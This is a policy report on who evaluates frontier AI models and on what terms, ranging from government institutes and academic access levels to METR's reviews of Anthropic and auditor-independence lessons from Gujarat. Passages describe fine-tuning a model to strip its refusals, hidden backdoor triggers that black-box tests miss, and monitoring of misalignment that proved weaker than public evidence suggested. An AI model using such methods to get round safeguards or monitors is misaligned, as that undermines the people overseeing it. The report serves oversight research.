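| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, privileged communications |
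| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 27 emails and a letter telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The oldest message to companies dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing customers for early access before they had finished the rules. The government identified the draft order as the record covering its legal authority for the process, so its explanation of that authority is also secret.

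Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models on it. But the White House could keep the tasks secret, as NIST does with its face photographs, and still publish who runs the tests, what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold, and how a company qualifies as a trusted partner. The White House argues that releasing even the framework's text could damage national security, but no court appears to have ruled on that claim.

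The Federation of American Scientists objects for a different reason. The NSA's director, it argues, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers. However, these centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would be a cheaper improvement.

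### How fairness left the remit

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the British institute in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks of AI, including "social harms like bias and misinformation", as The Independent recalled. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

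In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented this as continuity. He said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. His account is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, the UK government (2025) said others were dealing with bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

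The evidence that NIST has given up work on bias is less direct. In its May announcement, NIST mentioned only national security, product improvement and international competition. One press release does not prove that NIST has dropped bias, but the omission is consistent with the White House's instruction to remove references to diversity from NIST's risk guide.

Both governments still test fairness elsewhere, notably in face recognition. Dividing the work also makes sense, because testing for weapons risks requires secret knowledge and unusual access, while university researchers have found bias in hiring decisions with only black-box access. But those researchers must usually wait until a model is on sale, so if the institutes with early access do not look for bias, probably nobody outside the company will find it before release.

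The two subjects are also less separate than they appear in the new remit. If a model refuses to write a phishing message in English but writes one in Swahili, that security problem leaves Swahili speakers less protected from fraud than English speakers.

### Grants for research on society

AISI also funds outside research. In May 2024, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* announced grants for "systemic AI safety", which concerns the institutions and infrastructure around AI rather than the models. For instance, a project to limit fake images might change how a social media platform spreads them.

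The AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20. Each project got up to £200,000 for about a year, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The 20 grants total at most £4 million, less than half of the announced sum. AISI had planned larger grants for a second phase.

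Much of the research is about people who work with AI. Queen Mary University of London is studying how workplaces can counter AI risks, and Ulster University is examining the use of AI agents in judicial decisions. Other projects come closer to testing a product. The University of Southampton and its partners are assessing how well models can work out where a photograph was taken, an ability that could help a stalker. A tester can measure this by giving a model photographs from known places and recording how far off its guesses are. Researchers at Oxford are working on how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer. None of the 20 project titles mentions bias or discrimination.

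*Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute (AISI) guide for applicants, gives recipients ownership of what they produce. It requires them to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and to release any software as open source. A grantee can therefore publish a result that embarrasses a company without asking AISI or the company for permission.

None of the guide's 21 questions is about access to models, and AISI's agreements with developers evidently do not automatically cover its grantees. A grantee who wants to test a commercial model would have to use the public version or negotiate with the developer, and could not count on getting a model before its release or without its safeguards.

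AISI has since awarded a larger sum for research on making AI systems safer and more predictable. In March 2026 it gave £27 million to 60 teams in eight countries under its Alignment Project, as Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. The average grant of £450,000 is more than twice the maximum for a systemic safety project. The research may produce better tests, but judging existing products is not the programme's main purpose.

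### A competition to build benchmarks

Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, ran a competition in 2026 to fund tests directly. It offered at least £4.5 million for projects costing £500,000 to £750,000 and lasting six to twelve months. That would fund roughly 9 to 15 projects if the grants cover 60% to 70% of costs. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* limits the projects to health and life sciences and to advanced materials, such as those for aircraft and semiconductors.

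Each project must produce an open benchmark, with a defined task, a dataset and software that anyone can use to run the test. It must also produce a larger dataset and a plan for using it, including commercially. The benchmark is meant to be a representative sample of the larger dataset.

Suppose a company assembles 100,000 annotated records of how patients responded to drugs. It publishes 2,000 of them as a benchmark and licenses the rest to AI developers for training. A developer that buys the licence will probably score well, because its model was trained on records collected and labelled in the same way as those in the benchmark. A hospital comparing scores could not tell whether the model would do as well with other patients. Developers could also train on the 2,000 published records.

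The rules favour businesses. Universities can take part but cannot lead, every project must include a small or medium-sized company, and Innovate UK will reject applicants who cannot estimate the size of their market. This could keep a benchmark running after the grant ends, since someone will be earning money from the data. But the people who build the test may then depend on sales to the developers whose models it measures.

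The scope and funding rules do not provide for access to developers' models. Open benchmarks have little need for such access, because a developer can run them itself and anyone else can run them on a released model. These benchmarks can show, for example, how accurately a model predicts a drug's effects, but projects do not have to compare error rates between groups of patients or look for dangerous behaviour.

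### Three tests by an international network

The British and American institutes also belong to the international network of AI institutes, which published three joint tests between late 2024 and mid-2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in those tests.

In the November 2024 pilot, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, which covered 14 languages, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise, in February 2025, combined hacking tests with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, which Singapore ran on two models with downloadable weights. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaking private data, helping with fraud and carrying out cyberattacks.

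Adan and colleagues ask about four dimensions of any such test. *Power* is who decides what the test measures and how to score it, and who controls the computers, data, money and models it uses. *Access* is the terms on which a tester can use those resources, including for how long. *Adequacy* is whether the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system. *Independence* is whether the tester can choose the subject, run the test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone else's permission.

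They first applied these questions to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, including Kenya's part in two of the joint tests.

| Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Projects | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the language exercise | None |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Barcelona ultrasound study, Georgia Tech medical study | Not assessed |
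| Partly Kenya | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the agent exercise | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench language benchmarks | Partial |
| African team | Shared | Lelapa AI's language model | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI's speech study, SAfriSenti tweet study | High |
| African team | No models run | Critique of a medical benchmark, review of AI in universities | Over their own analysis only |

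Designing a test gave researchers only partial independence from the companies whose models they tested. For Uhura, for instance, researchers chose the questions and translated them into six African languages, but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The researchers could publish what they found, but could not continue testing if the companies cut off access.

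A shortage of computers does not explain every case. The Barcelona researchers used a single ordinary graphics card to test software on fetal scans from five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but researchers in Spain did all the analysis.

The pattern is less striking than it looks in the table, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They acknowledge that a team without its own resources could hardly score highly. The two projects with high independence also mainly tested models that the teams had trained or adapted themselves. These teams controlled their work, but they were not outsiders checking a company's product. None of the twelve projects had documented access to a commercial model before release.

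### Who ran the models

To find out whether the problem was specific to Africa, Adan and colleagues recorded the role each of the ten members played in the joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises led or given new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
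| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Canada is rich, so national income cannot be the whole explanation. It may have preferred to contribute translations and analysis. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The agreement might give Canada a larger role.

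Kenya contributed a great deal to the agent exercise without controlling it. Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools an agent would need to attempt them. They also translated the test data into Swahili. Singapore then ran the tasks on its own platform. AI models scored the results, human reviewers checked them using Singapore's guides, and Singapore led the analysis. The Kenyan researchers annotated the Swahili results and are credited as co-authors of the report.

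Kenya had the *power* to choose some of the content, but it did not set the scoring or, as far as the reports show, run a model. Its *access* came through Singapore, with no published terms on how long it would last. The local fraud tasks made the exercise more *adequate* for Kenya, but the scoring made it less so. AI scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's *independence* as minimal. Kenya had no documented right to rerun the tasks on newer models to find out, for example, whether they would help with phishing in Swahili.

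When one institute runs everything, the settings stay the same for every language, so the results are easier to compare, and ten institutes do not each have to pay for the same computing. But the people best able to notice bad scoring in Swahili had little control over the scoring system. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise and be free to publish separately. Direct access would have been fairly easy to arrange in the language exercise, because anyone could download the two models.

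The study relies on public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Kenya may have run a model even when a report doesn't mention it. The twelve African projects are those with enough documentation to study, not a representative sample. Two of them are also joint tests, so the two halves of the study overlap. Three researchers agreed on the ratings by discussion and did not report how often they initially disagreed. They plan to interview participants, who could say whether Kenya asked to run the models.

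## How academics get access to commercial models

A university team might use a grant to test whether a commercial language model that employers use to screen CVs favours applicants of one race, and whether the model would help a criminal run an investment fraud. The grant pays for staff and computing, but the developer decides how much of the model the team can see. Universities do not get the early access that government institutes negotiate.

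### From the chat window to the company's records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which tests each kind of access allows. Testers can do least with the public chatbot. They can enter pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name to find out whether the product ever gives an ordinary user biased advice. They cannot find out whether the model can explain how to commit fraud, because a refusal may come from a separate filter rather than from the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that message limits can leave testers with too few results for statistical significance.

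An application programming interface (API) lets the team's own software send the requests. The team can include an employer's instructions in each request, submit thousands of pairs of CVs and measure the gap in interview rates. But the team cannot rule out that some rare phrase would make the model drop its safeguards. If a model reads text in 100,000 different units, called tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages, so the team has to guess which ones to try. Casper and colleagues therefore consider such tests unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

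Some APIs also report the probability of each token in a reply. The probability of the whole reply is then:

P(reply) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of a token given everything before it. Suppose the lethal recommendation in the clinics example consisted of three tokens with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 1%. Its probability would be 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. If the API can score a reply that the team supplies, one request would reveal a risk that otherwise takes about 60,000 conversations to catch. The catch is that this figure covers one exact wording after one exact prompt, and a model can recommend the same dose in many ways.

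Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the team chooses. The team could use a few hundred examples in which the model answers questions it would normally refuse, then ask about the fraud again. If the model gives a workable plan, and the examples did not teach it how, that suggests it had the knowledge all along. The team would learn what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, but not how often it would have helped a fraudster before fine-tuning.

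With the weights and activations, the team can look for internal patterns that track an applicant's race, remove them and check whether the interview decisions change, as Karvonen and Marks did with open-weight models. This helps to show whether the model uses race, which matters because, as Casper and colleagues note, a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. The team can also calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful reply. But the weights do not show whether the developer knew about the bias.

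Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for training data, source code, internal test results and other information about how a company built and deployed a model. A team that found a gap in interview rates when testing a model on pairs of CVs could use this access to check whether the company had already found the gap. It could also search the training data for its own test questions, in case the model had memorised them. The team would still need to run the model to see how it treats a new pair of CVs, so a company that opens its files but restricts use of the model prevents some tests.

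Testers also use the labels for these access levels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique, one that requires full or nearly full access to the model's workings. Charnock and colleagues call it "grey-box" unless the tester can also change the mathematical goal of the training. A report that lists what the testers could do is therefore more useful than one that gives only a label.

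*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for testing AI systems with simple queries. It says this black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it provides direct evidence about the system, works whatever is inside it and carries less risk than deeper access. Testers can also repeat a question to an AI system as often as necessary, which makes the method suitable. The argument is convincing for the CV test, where what matters is who gets an interview, but less so for the fraud test.

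Even good access is of little use if testers don't have it for long enough. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough time to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

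### Minimum conditions in the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. From the summary by Adan and colleagues and the clauses that Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes, its main conditions are:

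- technical access sufficient for the question, with open-ended queries as the minimum and access to the model's internals as the ideal
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- the tester's control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results
- no organisational or financial control of the tester by the developer
- clear disclosure of potential conflicts of interest

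The university team could probably meet all six for its CV test with an ordinary API account. The fraud test would need more access, because under the standard the access required depends on the property being tested.

The researcher Bak-Coleman objects mainly to the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. The checklist covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. In an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist answer was still "No". HUD's stricter rules for housing testers exclude anyone with an affiliation in the past year.

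He also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a tester from softening a report in the hope of an invitation to test the next model. This problem is harder to solve with a disclosure rule, because the tester and the company may never discuss it. A university team that tests only public models has less reason to soften its reports, because it does not depend on such invitations.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*. They want evaluators who work inside a company to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and to be protected from retaliation for unflattering findings. Companies could still ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and for reasons such as security and customers' privacy.

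### Credits and invitations from developers

Developers give some researchers free API credits. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000. At an assumed price of two cents each, the 60,000 conversations in the clinics example would cost $1,200.

The Uhura team used credits from a developer. Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partly under a researcher's control, because the developer can withdraw them, and a philanthropic grant as fully under the researcher's control while it lasts. The team would do better to pay for the API from its grant and use any credits for extra tests. It could still lose access, because a developer can also close a paying customer's account.

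An academic team would usually need an invitation to get more than API access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers largely decide what outsiders test, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. The EU code limits this control a little. According to Fortune (2026), it says that developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators free access for testing. But companies can choose whether to sign the code.

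*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the company and the evaluators agree on access before work begins, so that the company cannot restrict it after a worrying finding. The company could log the evaluators' activity, set terms for revoking their access and require them to use its devices. But too much control over their notes and records would undermine the independence of the assessment.

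### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A review by METR shows how much difference an invitation can make. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* on its models. The section on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

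METR read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

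METR concluded from examples Anthropic had withheld from the public that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report could also have judged the risk to be low, but trusted the monitoring too much. That error would be more serious with a more capable model, because the model's limited ability would no longer be a reason to consider the risk low.

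METR's evidence was also narrow because it came solely from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes. Readers still have to trust METR's account of examples they cannot see.

METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the automation of AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

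Here too, the private report differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that figure, but readers could not tell from it how close the factor was to two.

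Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Under this approach, METR would check Anthropic's monitoring directly as well as reading about it.

### Safe harbour for uninvited testers

University researchers may have to break a developer's rules to test its model without an invitation. To find out whether the model helps with fraud, for example, they must ask it for that help, and the company's systems may treat them as criminals. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

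In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on privacy and disclosure. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

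A company that promises not to sue can still close a researcher's account halfway through a test. By March 2024 OpenAI had extended its promise not to sue to cover academic research on model safety. Cohere, another developer, allowed adversarial testing of its API if researchers disclosed the flaws they found, but made no explicit promise not to sue.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling on developers and policymakers to introduce safe harbours. They want these to protect only testers who follow established good practice, since otherwise a fraudster could claim protection by posing as a researcher. They also want to ensure that someone remains liable for any harm.

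A safe harbour would not give the team any more access than a customer has. If it depended on a company's policy, it would also be weaker than the legal protection for housing testers.

### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Developers may not want to hand over a model's weights, and a tester may not want to hand over its questions, in case the developer trains on them. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, offers a way to keep both secret:

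1. The developer encrypts the model and the tester encrypts the questions.
2. Both sides inspect the test program and agree on what results it may release.
3. The chip produces a signed record of the program inside the enclave. Each side releases its decryption key only if the record matches the program they approved.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The agreed results also limit how much the developer can learn about the questions. For a test of 1,000 questions, an overall score has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most about 10 bits of information, while a list of which answers were right could reveal up to 1,000 bits. A developer that runs the test repeatedly will learn more each time, as with the hidden medical scans.

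In 2024 Andrew Trask and colleagues reported on a pilot that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran with Anthropic and Britain's AISI. The partners used low-risk stand-ins for the secret model and test data. They showed that the procedure could work, but not that it was practical for a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably still need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. For example, everyone in an enclave test has to be online at the same time.

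The university team could use an enclave to test the hiring model on real CVs without showing the developer the applicants' details. It would have to plan its tests carefully, because it could read a strange reply and follow up on it only if both sides had agreed to release such replies. The team would also need proof that the encrypted model was the one employers use, and the developer would still have to agree to take part.

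### The National Deep Inference Fabric

A team that cannot examine the internals of a commercial model can study an open-weight one instead, but the largest are too big for most university departments to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so the team would need at least eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model.

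The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides such computers to researchers. The National Science Foundation gave it about $9 million, and David Bau of Northeastern University, one of Casper's co-authors, leads the project. A researcher uses a free tool called NNsight to write a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. NDIF runs the program on a shared model and returns the requested values. Sharing the model costs far less than giving every team its own copy.

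With NDIF, the team could look for racial bias inside an open-weight model and test whether changing the activations removes it. The team could not assume that a closed model from another company works the same way. But many employers may use products built on open-weight models, and in those cases the team would be studying the model the employers use, or one close to it.

A commercial developer could offer a service like NDIF for its closed models, letting testers run almost any analysis without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. NDIF already shows that remote study of a model's internals is technically possible, so the obstacle is partly commercial.

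### Europe's right to platform data

Unlike the university team, researchers who study the largest online platforms in the EU have a legal right to data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, they can apply to a national authority for non-public data about risks to society, including discrimination. The right covers platforms and search engines the Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025.

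Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The authority decides whether they qualify. A platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then suggest another way to provide suitable data.

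For instance, the team could use Article 40 to ask LinkedIn for data on which job adverts it shows to men and women, but not to demand the weights of a language model. A similar law for AI would need to include the right to run tests as well as receive data, because a developer's existing records may not contain the data the team needs.

A legal right to access does not guarantee that a company will cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under another part of the article. But researchers who depend on a company's goodwill cannot ask a regulator to fine it for refusing.

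### Theft, privacy and misuse

Developers have good reasons to be careful with deep access. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, and may sometimes be able to recover parts of the weights. Someone who evaluates several companies could accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. A malicious tester could use a version of the model without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack. Privacy is also a concern because internal records may contain customers' conversations.

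Charnock and colleagues think a leak is unlikely and that companies can probably manage the risks with temporary accounts, access logs and other measures that auditors already accept elsewhere. These measures take staff time, however, and a company may have few people with the right experience.

| Route | Theft of weights or methods | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits for the public API | Low risk, because the weights stay with the developer | No access to other customers' data | Normal safeguards stay on |
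| Invitation to work inside the company | Contracts and monitored devices reduce the risk | The company can exclude customers' data | The company vets testers and can revoke access |
| Safe harbour | No access beyond a customer's | Rules can forbid collecting users' data | Weakest protection, unless someone vets the testers |
| Secure enclave | Strong protection, because the weights stay encrypted | Strong protection for both sides' data | Only approved tests can run |
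| NDIF | Little to steal, because the weights are already public | No access to a company's records | Little added risk, because anyone can download the models |

Under the Digital Services Act, a public authority weighs trade secrets and privacy against the value of the research, instead of leaving the decision to the company.

The team needs only an API account for its CV test and assurance that the developer will not close the account. The developer risks little, so refusing a vetted university team a technical safe harbour is hard to justify. The fraud test poses a real risk of misuse if it requires a model without safeguards. An enclave would suit that test better, because the developer could approve the test program in advance and the team would never have free use of the model.

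## Who should pay evaluators and who should choose them

An evaluator with excellent access may still soften a report if the developer pays for it and can hire someone else next time. Economists have tested a remedy for this problem on factories in western India, and several proposals from late 2026 would apply similar remedies to AI.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification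 for a false report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about $800. Factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

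With the regulator's help, the economists ran a two-year randomised trial on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 factories in the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
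4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers calculated an auditor's error on each pollutant as:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of chimney smoke, the college measures 200, and the standard deviation is 100, the error is (140 − 200) / 100, or −0.6. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings all matched the college's would score zero.

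The old system produced unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal dust limit of 150 milligrams, most of them narrowly. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

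Pollution was also lower at the factories in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre; the legal limit is 30. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping extreme readings from a few factories shrinks the average reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

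The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer may have just as little to fear if no regulator acts on its evaluators' findings.

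### Which part of the reform worked

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories in the new system received them together. There were too few factories to test each change separately. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and reported pollution at these factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the rise.

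Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, checks and adequate fees depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but is not checked can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If auditors are checked but not randomly assigned, they can still win customers through a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to skip them.

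Gujarat later adopted only some parts of the reform. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that helped run the trial, describes software that has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015. Neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed price. But by 2019 the regulator had not introduced on-site repeat measurements, and officials instead checked the reports themselves, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the reform and did not adopt it.

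Neither account gives results for this reduced version, so it is unclear how much of the improvement survived. An AI scheme that copied only the assignment and the fixed fees would rely on a combination the trial did not test.

Repeat checks would be easier for AI in one way, since a second evaluator can run the same questions on the same model version if the developer keeps it available. They would be harder for open-ended investigations, where two competent teams might look for different things. An AI evaluator also needs longer to learn how a company works than an auditor needs to sample wastewater. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when they need that extra time.

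### A clearinghouse for AI evaluators

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body to stand between developers and their auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors who met minimum standards and assign one to each audit, and the government would oversee the auditing firms directly. Developers who opted in would pay fees to finance the audits and help new auditors enter the market.

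Under this scheme, a developer could not choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor would depend on the clearinghouse for its next job. Random assignment and central payment changed the same incentives in Gujarat.

The federation compares the plan to the independent checks on cars, toys, aircraft and company accounts. It says AI safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they select. That describes most of the commercial market, but "entirely" is too strong because government institutes and universities also test models.

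### Verification organisations and a compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues make a more detailed proposal in their November 2026 paper on independent verification organisations, which would be licensed groups of experts who check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The main difference from the clearinghouse is that the law would require companies to pay. Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies should pay because they create the risks, know most about them and profit from the products.

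Some people cite credit rating agencies as a warning against letting AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

Their system would work as follows:

1. Companies pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale.
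2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify and for which kinds of work.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified organisations to bid. Each submits a plan with the question, the methods and the evidence it needs.
4. The administrator compares the bidders' expertise, security and conflicts of interest before it compares prices. The company can object to an evaluator who has a conflict or lacks the right skills, but it cannot choose one.
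5. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.

Evaluators would not earn more for finding more failures, and they could not sell the company advice on fixing them. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The oversight body would also inspect some finished evaluations at random, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

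Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing schemes, but most are precedents for only part of their plan. American public companies must fund the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose and hire those auditors themselves. Drug companies' fees help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of clinical trials, but the agency is reviewing the companies' own test results. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

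The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, may be the closest model. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, but committees independent of both evaluate the research.

### University testing stations

Hollis Robbins wants taxpayers to fund AI testing. In *Toward University AI Testing Stations* (Robbins, 2026), published in December, she proposes that universities employ scholars to test AI models in their own fields and publish every result, including the failures. A cancer specialist, for example, could check whether popular chatbots correctly identify the best current treatment for a particular tumour.

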